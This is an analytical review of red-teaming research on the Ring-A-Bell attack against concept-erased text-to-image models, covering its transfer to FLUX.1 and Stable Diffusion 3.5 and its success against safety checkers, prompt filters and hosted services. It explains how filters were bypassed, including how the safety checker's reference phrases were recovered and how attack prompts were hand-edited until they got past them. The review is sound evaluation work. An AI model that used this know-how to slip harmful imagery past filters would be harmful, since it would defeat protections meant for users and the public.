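Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues seems to count against their conclusion. They shuffled the words of a prompt about a red car on a mountain highway and gave the jumbled versions to FLUX.1-dev. The pictures still showed a red car, mountains and a highway. FLUX.1 evidently responded to the separate words, which is what a gibberish prompt with a few recognisable words would need. Jiang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that T5 attends to the overall meaning of a sentence, but a jumbled sentence has little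 overall meaning. The experiment used a single base prompt, so it doesn't show how general this behaviour is.

They also ran Ring-A-Bell on FLUX.1-dev and concluded that it failed. The nudity results support that conclusion. The unerased model produced nudity from 44.04% of 109 ordinary I2P prompts and 40.36% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts. Across seven erased versions, the effect of using Ring-A-Bell prompts ranged from a 10-percentage-point drop in the nudity rate to a 4-point rise.

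On violence, by contrast, Ring-A-Bell gained 10 to 12 points on two versions of ESD and on Concept Ablation, but it also gained 10 points on the unerased model. The prompts therefore seem to have carried more violence than the originals without specifically getting around the erasure.

In a test on ten everyday things, including cars, airplanes and dogs, the share of images that a classifier recognised rose from 25.4% to 56.8% on one concept-erased model. The 56.8% is a union score, which counts a success if any of several attempts succeeds. Three independent attempts at 25.4% each would give about 58%, so the gain may come entirely from repeated attempts.

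Jiang and colleagues don't say which encoder they used to search for the prompts. If it was T5, their nudity results suggest that a T5 direction makes a weak attack. If it was CLIP, the results conflict with several others. Their version of the attack may also have been unusual. On one erased model, the pictures from its nudity prompts stayed very close to those from the original prompts, which is odd for a method that replaces the whole prompt.

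### Success on unprotected models

Farashah and colleagues measured a Ring-A-Bell success rate of 72.15% on unprotected FLUX.1-dev and 37.97% on Stable Diffusion 3.5-large. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) reports 82%, 83% and 79% on unprotected FLUX for three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts. These rates show that the attack can carry over to both models.

The order of these rates is also the opposite of what the shared-encoder explanation predicts, because FLUX.1 uses less of CLIP than Stable Diffusion 3.5 and should therefore have the lower rate. But the order isn't consistent across tests. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports 58.08% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a lower rate for FLUX.

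The same paper reports 56.34% for Infinity-8B, which predicts an image piece by piece. Infinity encodes prompts with a variant of T5 and has no CLIP encoder. This result would be the clearest evidence that prompts can work without a shared encoder, but the experimenters adapted Ring-A-Bell to the newer models and may have run the search on the targets' own encoders.

The gap between 72.15% and the 98.13% that Farashah and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't establish that a quarter of the effect disappears, because the two figures seem to come from different prompt sets. The percentages are consistent with 107 prompts on the older model and 79 on the newer two, and nobody has shown how the 79 would do on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

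Farashah and colleagues found that NudeNet had also flagged FLUX.1 pictures of clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs, so they rescored the FLUX.1 pictures with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image is safe. Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell from 72.15% to 46.84%, and MMA-Diffusion's fell from 67.90% to 11.50%. Detector error may therefore explain most of MMA-Diffusion's apparent success on FLUX.1, but much less of Ring-A-Bell's. It could also explain some of the 34-point gap between Ring-A-Bell's rates on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, since they didn't rescore the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures.

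### New encoders in an unchanged denoiser

Farashah and colleagues applied TEA to all three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5. FLUX.1-dev uses encoders of the same design as two of these, so they could load the modified CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5 straight into it without further training. These are the Ring-A-Bell success rates by NudeNet, in per cent:

| Protection | Stable Diffusion 3.5-large | FLUX.1-dev |
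|---|---|---|
| None | 37.97 | 72.15 |
| SAFREE | 26.58 | not tested |
| DES | 32.91 | 65.82 |
| TEA | 6.33 | 48.10 |

The denoisers stayed the same, so the drop must come from the encoders. LlavaGuard gives a larger relative drop for TEA on FLUX.1, from 46.84% to 16.46%.

Ring-A-Bell's prompts were the easiest for TEA to stop on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where none succeeded, but the hardest on FLUX.1. DES reduced MMA-Diffusion's success rate on FLUX.1 from 67.90% to 13.00% but barely affected Ring-A-Bell's. The detector probably explains part of the contrast, since the MMA-Diffusion pictures contained little real nudity to remove. But even when LlavaGuard judged the pictures, TEA left Ring-A-Bell at 16.46% and both MMA-Diffusion and P4D below 1%.

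One possible reason is that TEA trains on ordinary sentences. T5 may learn to neutralise a concept in a normal description but not in a string of many fragments related to that concept. The same training was enough for CLIP, perhaps because the old prompts depended on a precise position in CLIP's embedding space and a small change moved them off it.

Because TEA changed CLIP and T5 together, the experiment can't separate their contributions, but loading one modified encoder at a time would. A simpler test, which needs no training, would use the fact that common software for FLUX.1 accepts separate texts for its two encoders. An experimenter could search for a prompt that carries the concept of a car, give it to T5, and give CLIP a neutral caption. Swapping the two texts would then show how much CLIP's pooled vector can do alone. Given the architecture, T5 would probably account for almost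 all of the effect.

### The same prompts on both architectures

*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of the two architectures. The researchers applied the same six erasure methods to FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested both with prompts they had found using only the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

ESD and Concept Ablation also appeared in the original experiment. EraseAnything trains small added modules in the attention layers to suppress the concept. EAP identifies the related concepts that erasure damages most and protects them during training. ConceptPrune removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the concept, and MACE combines an exact edit of the attention weights with small trained modules.

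For nudity, Tae and colleagues used 95 I2P prompts and generated three images for each. Their main measure is strict and counts only explicit nudity. The table shows success rates in per cent, first for ordinary I2P prompts and then for Ring-A-Bell's.

| Erasure method | Built for | FLUX.1-dev | Change | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Both | 3.51 → 9.82 | +6.31 | 0.70 → 11.23 | +10.53 |
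| EraseAnything | FLUX.1 | 10.18 → 18.60 | +8.42 | 12.98 → 30.88 | +17.90 |
| Concept Ablation | Stable Diffusion | 18.60 → 39.30 | +20.70 | 10.53 → 9.47 | −1.06 |
| EAP | Stable Diffusion | 1.75 → 10.88 | +9.13 | 1.75 → 1.75 | 0.00 |
| ConceptPrune | Stable Diffusion | 9.47 → 29.12 | +19.65 | 23.86 → 22.81 | −1.05 |
| MACE | Stable Diffusion | 2.11 → 14.74 | +12.63 | 1.75 → 2.11 | +0.36 |

The average gain was about 13 points on FLUX.1 and 4 points on the model whose encoder the attacker had used. Tae and colleagues say that Ring-A-Bell transfers less well to FLUX.1 because its search is based on CLIP, but by this measure transfer to FLUX.1 was higher.

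They also report a permissive measure for the same pictures, which counts exposed armpits, bellies, feet and male chests as well. For violence, they made 768 images from 256 prompts and scored the images with Q16.

| Erasure method | Permissive nudity, FLUX.1 | Permissive nudity, SD 1.4 | Violence, FLUX.1 | Violence, SD 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 23.86 → 23.86 | 9.12 → 24.21 | 12.89 → 23.83 | 35.42 → 54.17 |
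| EraseAnything | 23.16 → 45.26 | 26.32 → 67.02 | 26.95 → 45.31 | 34.51 → 47.27 |
| Concept Ablation | 37.54 → 45.96 | 24.21 → 52.98 | 25.65 → 25.91 | 45.83 → 32.29 |
| EAP | 13.68 → 15.44 | 7.37 → 32.63 | 22.27 → 7.68 | 45.57 → 33.72 |
| ConceptPrune | 35.09 → 34.39 | 36.14 → 46.67 | 27.73 → 34.38 | 46.35 → 46.61 |
| MACE | 8.77 → 15.09 | 9.47 → 34.39 | 12.50 → 5.99 | 26.56 → 34.38 |

The permissive measure reverses the result. The average gain is about 6 points on FLUX.1 and 24 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it is larger on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under all six methods. On that model, the attack apparently often brought back bare skin but not explicit nudity. With Concept Ablation, for example, 53% of the pictures counted under the permissive measure but only 9% under the strict one.

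For violence, the average gain is between 2 and 3 points on both architectures. Ring-A-Bell's prompts did worse than the ordinary ones against EAP and MACE on FLUX.1, and against Concept Ablation and EAP on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A fixed string that suits a model badly can easily produce less violence than a readable prompt already known to produce it.

This second table calls for caution because five of the twelve Ring-A-Bell rates for violence are within 0.06 points of the permissive nudity rate for the same model and erasure method. For EraseAnything on FLUX.1, for example, the rates are 45.31% and 45.26%. Each of the five violence rates is as close as a count out of 768 can get to the matching nudity rate, which is a count out of 285. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, since the prompts and detectors were different and similar matches occur in the results for other attacks. At least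 one of the two sets of rates probably contains an error. The strict nudity rates don't match the violence rates in this way.

Tae and colleagues also tested artistic styles, with 50 prompts per artist. A picture counted as a success if a classifier ranked the artist in the top three of 129 classes.

| Artist and erasure method | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ESD | 0 → 10 | 4 → 18 |
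| Van Gogh, EraseAnything | 2 → 20 | 12 → 8 |
| Van Gogh, ConceptPrune | 14 → 16 | 12 → 18 |
| Picasso, ESD | 12 → 40 | 6 → 70 |
| Picasso, EraseAnything | 12 → 60 | 16 → 78 |
| Picasso, ConceptPrune | 10 → 70 | 26 → 70 |

Picasso's style reappeared far more often than Van Gogh's on both architectures. The attack may work better for Picasso's style, but gibberish prompts can also produce fragmented, crowded pictures that a classifier might mistake for cubism. Scoring pictures from prompts for an unrelated concept, such as cars, would show how often to expect that mistake.

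These results also conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who used the same 50 prompts and a similar classifier on FLUX.1. Their starting rates for Picasso were almost the same, at 10% for ESD and 14% for EraseAnything, yet even the union score was only 10% for both. The attack prompts probably differed.

### Why FLUX.1 might gain more

The strict nudity result would be hard to explain if transfer depended only on a shared encoder, but the way Tae and colleagues prepared the models makes it less surprising.

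Five of the six erasure methods were each designed for only one of the two architectures, and Tae and colleagues had to adapt them to the other. In all five cases, Ring-A-Bell gained more on the architecture to which the method had been adapted. The sixth method, ESD, has official code for both architectures, and Ring-A-Bell's gain against ESD was larger on Stable Diffusion 1.4, as the shared-encoder explanation predicts.

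The adaptations were sometimes substantial. Only the first stage of MACE was applied to FLUX.1. EAP normally trains everything except cross-attention, which has no equivalent in FLUX.1, so the adapted version trained the attention layers instead. The Stable Diffusion 1.4 version of EraseAnything omitted part of its training objective. The adapted versions weren't obviously weak on ordinary prompts, where the six erased models averaged 7.60% on FLUX.1 and 8.60% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. But an erasure can look complete on ordinary prompts and still fail under attack. Six methods are too few to be conclusive, and the pattern doesn't hold under the permissive measure.

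The starting prompts matter too. Before any erasure, the I2P prompts, which came from Stable Diffusion users, produced explicit nudity 52.28% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 19.65% on FLUX.1. A more explicit prompt therefore has more room to raise the rate on FLUX.1. With Concept Ablation, Ring-A-Bell's rate on FLUX.1 was 39.30%, twice the unerased model's rate on the I2P prompts, which suggests that the attack prompts were simply much more explicit. Tae and colleagues don't report Ring-A-Bell's rate on the unerased models, so one can't correct for this.

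*FlowErase-RL* (2026) allows that correction on FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version of the model. It measures success as the share of detected body parts that remains after erasure, with the same prompts. The table labels the three Ring-A-Bell sets 16, 38 and 77, presumably for their length in tokens. During sampling, DVE removes the part of the predicted velocity that points towards the concept.

| Erasure method | Ordinary I2P prompts | Ring-A-Bell, 16 | Ring-A-Bell, 38 | Ring-A-Bell, 77 |
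|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 69.60 | 41.36 | 44.13 | 61.28 |
| EraseAnything | 59.80 | 25.85 | 6.70 | 21.17 |
| DVE | 33.39 | 29.01 | 25.42 | 26.46 |
| FlowErase-RL | 8.80 | 11.73 | 8.73 | 14.76 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the erasure removed at least as large a share of the nudity with the attack prompts as with the ordinary ones. The attack prompts still produced nudity on erased models, but apparently because they were so explicit and the erasure was incomplete. If they had bypassed the erasure, a larger share of the nudity should have remained than with ordinary prompts. In the original experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a similar correction left signs of a real bypass for SLD-Max and the negative prompt.

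Readable words would explain how T5 can encode a prompt found with CLIP as explicit. T5 has its own vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and splits the string differently from CLIP, so any effect that depends on CLIP's particular fragments should mostly disappear, while whole words keep their meaning. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* describes the Ring-A-Bell prompts as irregular and often free of common words, but a string can be mostly nonsense and still contain two or three of the plain concept words that Hsu and colleagues had to alter for hosted services.

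An experimenter could delete every recognisable concept word from the prompts and run the remaining text on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1. If the shared encoder matters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and readable words matter on FLUX.1, the deletion should reduce the attack's success much more on FLUX.1.

### Generators that use a language model

Some recent generators, such as Qwen-Image, encode the prompt with a large language model and have no CLIP encoder. There appear to be no published tests of Ring-A-Bell on such models. They would make a better test than FLUX.1 because any success would have to come from the text itself. Tae and colleagues report that the official ESD code already supports FLUX.2-Klein, which also uses a language model as its encoder, so the experiment looks feasible. If the prompts work because they contain readable words, the successful ones should be those from which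 a person could guess the concept.

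## Filters, safety checkers and hosted services

Readable concept words may help a Ring-A-Bell prompt work on a generator with an unfamiliar text encoder, but they also make the prompt easier to block. Many systems rely on blocking such prompts, and their generators can still draw the concept.

### The image checker

Hsu and colleagues repeated their original experiment with Stable Diffusion's safety checker switched on. On the otherwise unprotected model, Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell from 93.68% to 30.53% for nudity, but only from 96.4% to 82.8% for violence. On the protected models, too, the checker reduced the success rate more for nudity than for violence. The table gives the success rate with the checker on and the percentage of pictures showing the concept that the checker failed to block.

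| Model | Nudity, success (%) | Nude pictures let through (%) | Violence, success (%) | Violent pictures let through (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 30.53 | 33 | 82.8 | 86 |
| ESD | 9.47 | 26 | 49.2 | 91 |
| SLD-Max | 7.37 | 18 | 18 | 94 |
| SLD-Strong | 12.63 | 21 | 44 | 88 |
| SLD-Medium | 35.79 | 39 | 68.4 | 90 |
| Negative prompt | 8.42 | 24 | 68 | 85 |
| Concept Ablation | 37.89 | 42 | 85.2 | 87 |
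| Forget-Me-Not | 28.42 | 42 | 74.4 | 93 |

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, had already found the reason. The checker runs the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder, which gives a vector v, and compares v with 17 fixed vectors c₁ to c₁₇. It replaces the picture with a black one if

cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any i

where tᵢ is a threshold set separately for each concept. The developers had published the 17 vectors but not the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the phrases exactly and found close matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, so the checker has nothing to compare violence with.

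The safety checker still blocked 34 of the 241 violent pictures from the unprotected model. Some of these may have contained nudity, and others were probably false alarms. When Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15, but it blocked none when they put other people in the same scene.

The reference vectors come from a CLIP text encoder, as Ring-A-Bell's concept direction does. But the checker compares them with the picture and never receives the prompt or its embedding, so a gibberish string and a plain sentence that lead to the same picture get the same result. The share of offending pictures that the checker catches, q in the formula h′(z) · (1 − q), was about 0.67 for nudity on the unprotected model and 0.14 for violence. A developer could raise the violence figure by adding reference vectors for blood and weapons,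 which would lower Ring-A-Bell's success rate without any change to the concept direction, the prompts or the generator.

Filter coverage varies just as much without an attack. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested image filters on prompts from 14 risk categories. With a CLIP-based filter for sexual content, 14% of the explicit prompts still produced a risky picture, compared with 84% of the prompts about weapons. With the Q16 filter, the figures were 72% for explicit prompts and 30% for prompts about weapons.

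On the unprotected model, the checker let through 29 of 89 nude pictures from Ring-A-Bell's prompts but only 7 of 50 from the original prompts. This is surprising, because Ring-A-Bell's prompts carry the concept strongly, which should make their pictures easier to recognise. The checker may have missed more of them because they were stranger. In tests on five erased models, Komaei Koma and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell's pictures matched the original request poorly, and none passed a combined test of nudity, match and visual quality. NudeNet looks for individual body parts, whereas the checker condenses the whole picture into one vector, so a distorted picture could trigger NudeNet but not the checker.

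### Filters on the prompt

A filter that acts on text never gets as far as a picture. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compares several filters of both kinds on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The starting prompts were 100 from each of four I2P categories (sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content), and these are the averages for Ring-A-Bell:

| Filter | What it examines | Prompts that passed (%) | Passed and gave a flagged picture (%) |
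|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Prompt | 32 | 28 |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 5 | 4 |
| GuardT2I | A plainer rewording of the prompt | 55 | 49 |
| Latent Guard | A learned representation of the prompt | 87 | 79 |
| Stable Diffusion's own checker | Picture | 78 | 64 |
| CLIP-based filter | Picture | 83 | 71 |
| Image classifier | Picture | 91 | 79 |
| Text classifier and CLIP-based filter together | Both | 4 | 3 |

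The text classifier stopped nearly everything, and adding an image filter made almost no difference. Stable Diffusion's own checker let 78% through, which is unsurprising since only one of the four categories is sexual.

In the keyword row, about a third of the prompts contained no listed word, and seven eighths of those still produced a flagged picture, so the attack doesn't need the listed words. How strongly this supports hidden associations depends on the list, because a list with few words for violence or crime would pass prompts full of such words. Some of the flagged pictures may also be harmless, because Q16 checked three of the four categories and it flags many harmless pictures.

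On sexual content alone, far fewer prompts passed. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, took 100 test prompts from each of three collections and sent them to SDXL-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, before and after Ring-A-Bell had rewritten them. These are the shares that got past each filter:

| Filter | Unmodified prompts (%) | Ring-A-Bell prompts (%) |
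|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 31, 9, 46 | 9, 6, 5 |
| Text embedding | 10, 15, 13 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Image embedding | 18, 53, 37 | 29, 30, 28 |

The attack did worse than no attack against both text filters. These results suggest that the search tends to add unsafe keywords. The search objective does not reward avoiding them, although the same paper describes Ring-A-Bell as crafting prompts that do.

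It also makes sense that the embedding filter caught every prompt. A large strength coefficient η pushes a prompt's embedding far along the concept direction, which a classifier trained on embeddings should detect easily. An attacker may therefore face a trade-off, since a larger η helps overcome guidance but could also make the prompt easier to detect. Nobody seems to have measured this by varying η against a filter. Latent Guard also works on a representation of the prompt rather than its wording, yet it let 87% through, so the training of such a filter evidently matters a great deal.

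A filter can also look for unnatural text instead of the concept itself. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf gibberish detector on Ring-A-Bell's prompts, and it flagged every one. The prompts' mean perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, was 4,736, compared with 505 for the original I2P prompts. But the detector also flagged 51% of the original prompts, which real users had written. People often write image prompts as strings of names and style words, so a service that rejected all unnatural text would block many ordinary customers' prompts.

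None of these filters changes how the generator responds to a prompt. A prompt that fails a gibberish test may still produce the concept in five different models from which it was erased.

### Four hosted services in 2023

Hsu and colleagues also tried some of their prompts on Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Runway's Gen-2 and a hosted version of Stable Diffusion XL. They report that the first three blocked nearly all the nudity prompts in their original form, so the researchers edited them by hand. The paper counts the tokens changed per prompt, on average, before a service produced the concept:

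| Service | Tokens changed, nudity | Tokens changed, violence |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.33 | 0 |

The search had produced 16-token prompts, so for nudity on the first three services, the hand edits involved more than twice as many tokens as the attack prompt contained. The prompt that reached the generator was largely a person's work, and its embedding could have been far from the search's target.

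The editing also makes this a query attack that starts from a Ring-A-Bell prompt, rather than a test of prompts prepared entirely offline. Counting the changes a prompt needs before it succeeds implies that someone sent it, looked at the result and tried again.

The main text gives no success rate for any of the services. The averages seem to cover only prompts that eventually worked. Each average is a whole number or ends in a half, third or quarter, which suggests that it comes from only a few prompts.

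The services seem to differ more in their filtering than in how well the prompts transfer. Producing violent images took about five changes on Midjourney and Gen-2 but 35.5 on DALL·E 2, which, according to its documentation, checked both prompts and pictures and had adult content removed from its training data. Midjourney and Gen-2 also needed seven times as many changes for nudity as for violence, which would be odd if the text encoder were the main obstacle.

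Ring-A-Bell's prompts needed almost no editing to work on Stable Diffusion XL, whose published design includes the CLIP encoder that Ring-A-Bell searches with, alongside a larger one. The shared encoder could explain this result, but a lax filter could explain it equally well, and the hosted service didn't disclose its filters. For the other three services, outsiders knew neither the filters nor the exact encoders. All four services have changed since these tests, so the figures don't describe how they behave today.

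Hsu and colleagues ran one small control on DALL·E 2. They applied two sets of hand edits to a starting prompt and to the Ring-A-Bell prompt made from it, and tried each version five times. The edited starting prompt never produced nudity, while the edited Ring-A-Bell prompt did so in three of five tries with one set of edits and in all five with the other. So for this prompt, the edits alone weren't enough, and the string from the search contributed to the result.

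It's much less clear that the Ring-A-Bell string helped because of the concept direction. The string contained recognisable concept words, while the starting prompt was only suggestive. A fairer control would have applied the same edits to a plain request for the concept, to test whether the search added anything beyond vocabulary.

### Later measurements

In the later literature surveyed here, only *PLA* (2025), which introduces a competing attack, reports success rates for Ring-A-Bell on hosted services. It tests 20 nudity prompts and 20 violence prompts on DALL·E 3 and Stability AI's online service. Its metric, ASR-4, probably counts a prompt as a success if any of four images shows the concept.

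| Concept | Attack | Stability AI (%) | DALL·E 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Ring-A-Bell | 31.27 | 26.97 |
| Nudity | Query-free attack | 39.18 | 30.26 |
| Violence | Ring-A-Bell | 46.24 | 51.31 |
| Violence | Query-free attack | 13.62 | 9.08 |

These rates look substantial, but there is no row for unmodified prompts to compare them with. The query-free attack by Zhuang and colleagues is a rough substitute for that baseline, since it had little effect in the original experiment. It beat Ring-A-Bell on nudity at both services. Ring-A-Bell did far better on violence. This may mean that its prompts help get violent content past the services' safeguards, or only that they describe violence more explicitly.

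The figures are puzzling, because a share of 20 prompts has to be a multiple of five percentage points, and none of them is. For violence, Ring-A-Bell is also the only one of the seven attacks compared that did better on DALL·E 3 than on Stability AI's service.

Attacks on DALL·E 3 are harder to explain through embeddings because OpenAI's interface has a language model rewrite each prompt before the generator receives it. If the language model turns gibberish into a fluent sentence, the generator encodes that sentence, and the position that the search found in CLIP's embedding space has no effect. Any success must then come from how the language model interpreted the string.

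Comparing these rates with those of other attacks wouldn't help much either. According to a survey in *RISE* (2026), published DALL·E 3 results differ in the version tested, the number of prompts allowed, the denominator, the type of content and the judge. The survey also lists JPA and the query-free attack among the methods whose own papers report no DALL·E 3 success rate.

Current services add more layers of checks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, a language model first checks whether the request breaks OpenAI's policies. A second model, trained to reason about both text and pictures, then checks everything sent to the generator and the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

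OpenAI tested the 2.5 system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The system's two models showed the user an unsafe picture for 1.09% and 1.41% of these prompts. The card doesn't describe any of the prompts as found through an open encoder, so these rates can't be compared with Ring-A-Bell's. For sexual content, the first model produced a safe picture for 10.4% of requests, the system blocked 89.1%, and an unsafe picture reached the user for 0.52%. The blocked share doesn't separate requests stopped before the generator ran from pictures stopped afterwards. There appear to be no published tests of Ring-A-Bell's prompts on this system.

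### Three factors and one number

On a hosted service, an attack has to clear several stages in turn:

P(success) = p · h · (1 − q)

Here p is the probability that the prompt passes the text filters, h is the probability that the generator then draws the concept, and q is the probability that the image filters block the resulting picture. Transfer concerns only h, but an outsider usually observes only the product p × h × (1 − q).

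Suppose two services ban pictures of cars, and both let 80% of car pictures past their image filters. The first has a strict text filter (p = 0.05) and a generator that responds strongly to the attack prompts (h = 0.9). The second has a lax text filter (p = 0.9) and a generator that barely responds (h = 0.05). The attack succeeds 3.6% of the time on both, even though it transfers almost completely to the first service's generator and hardly at all to the second's.

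A refusal message reveals slightly more than the success rate because it shows that a filter intervened, but it leaves h unknown for that prompt. The prompts that get through may also be unrepresentative. If a text filter removes the prompts with the most concept words, results from the rest could understate how well the full set would have worked.

The company that runs a service could measure h directly by switching off the filters on an internal copy and recording what the generator produces. It would need to run plain requests and random strings alongside the Ring-A-Bell prompts to find out whether the concept direction matters there.
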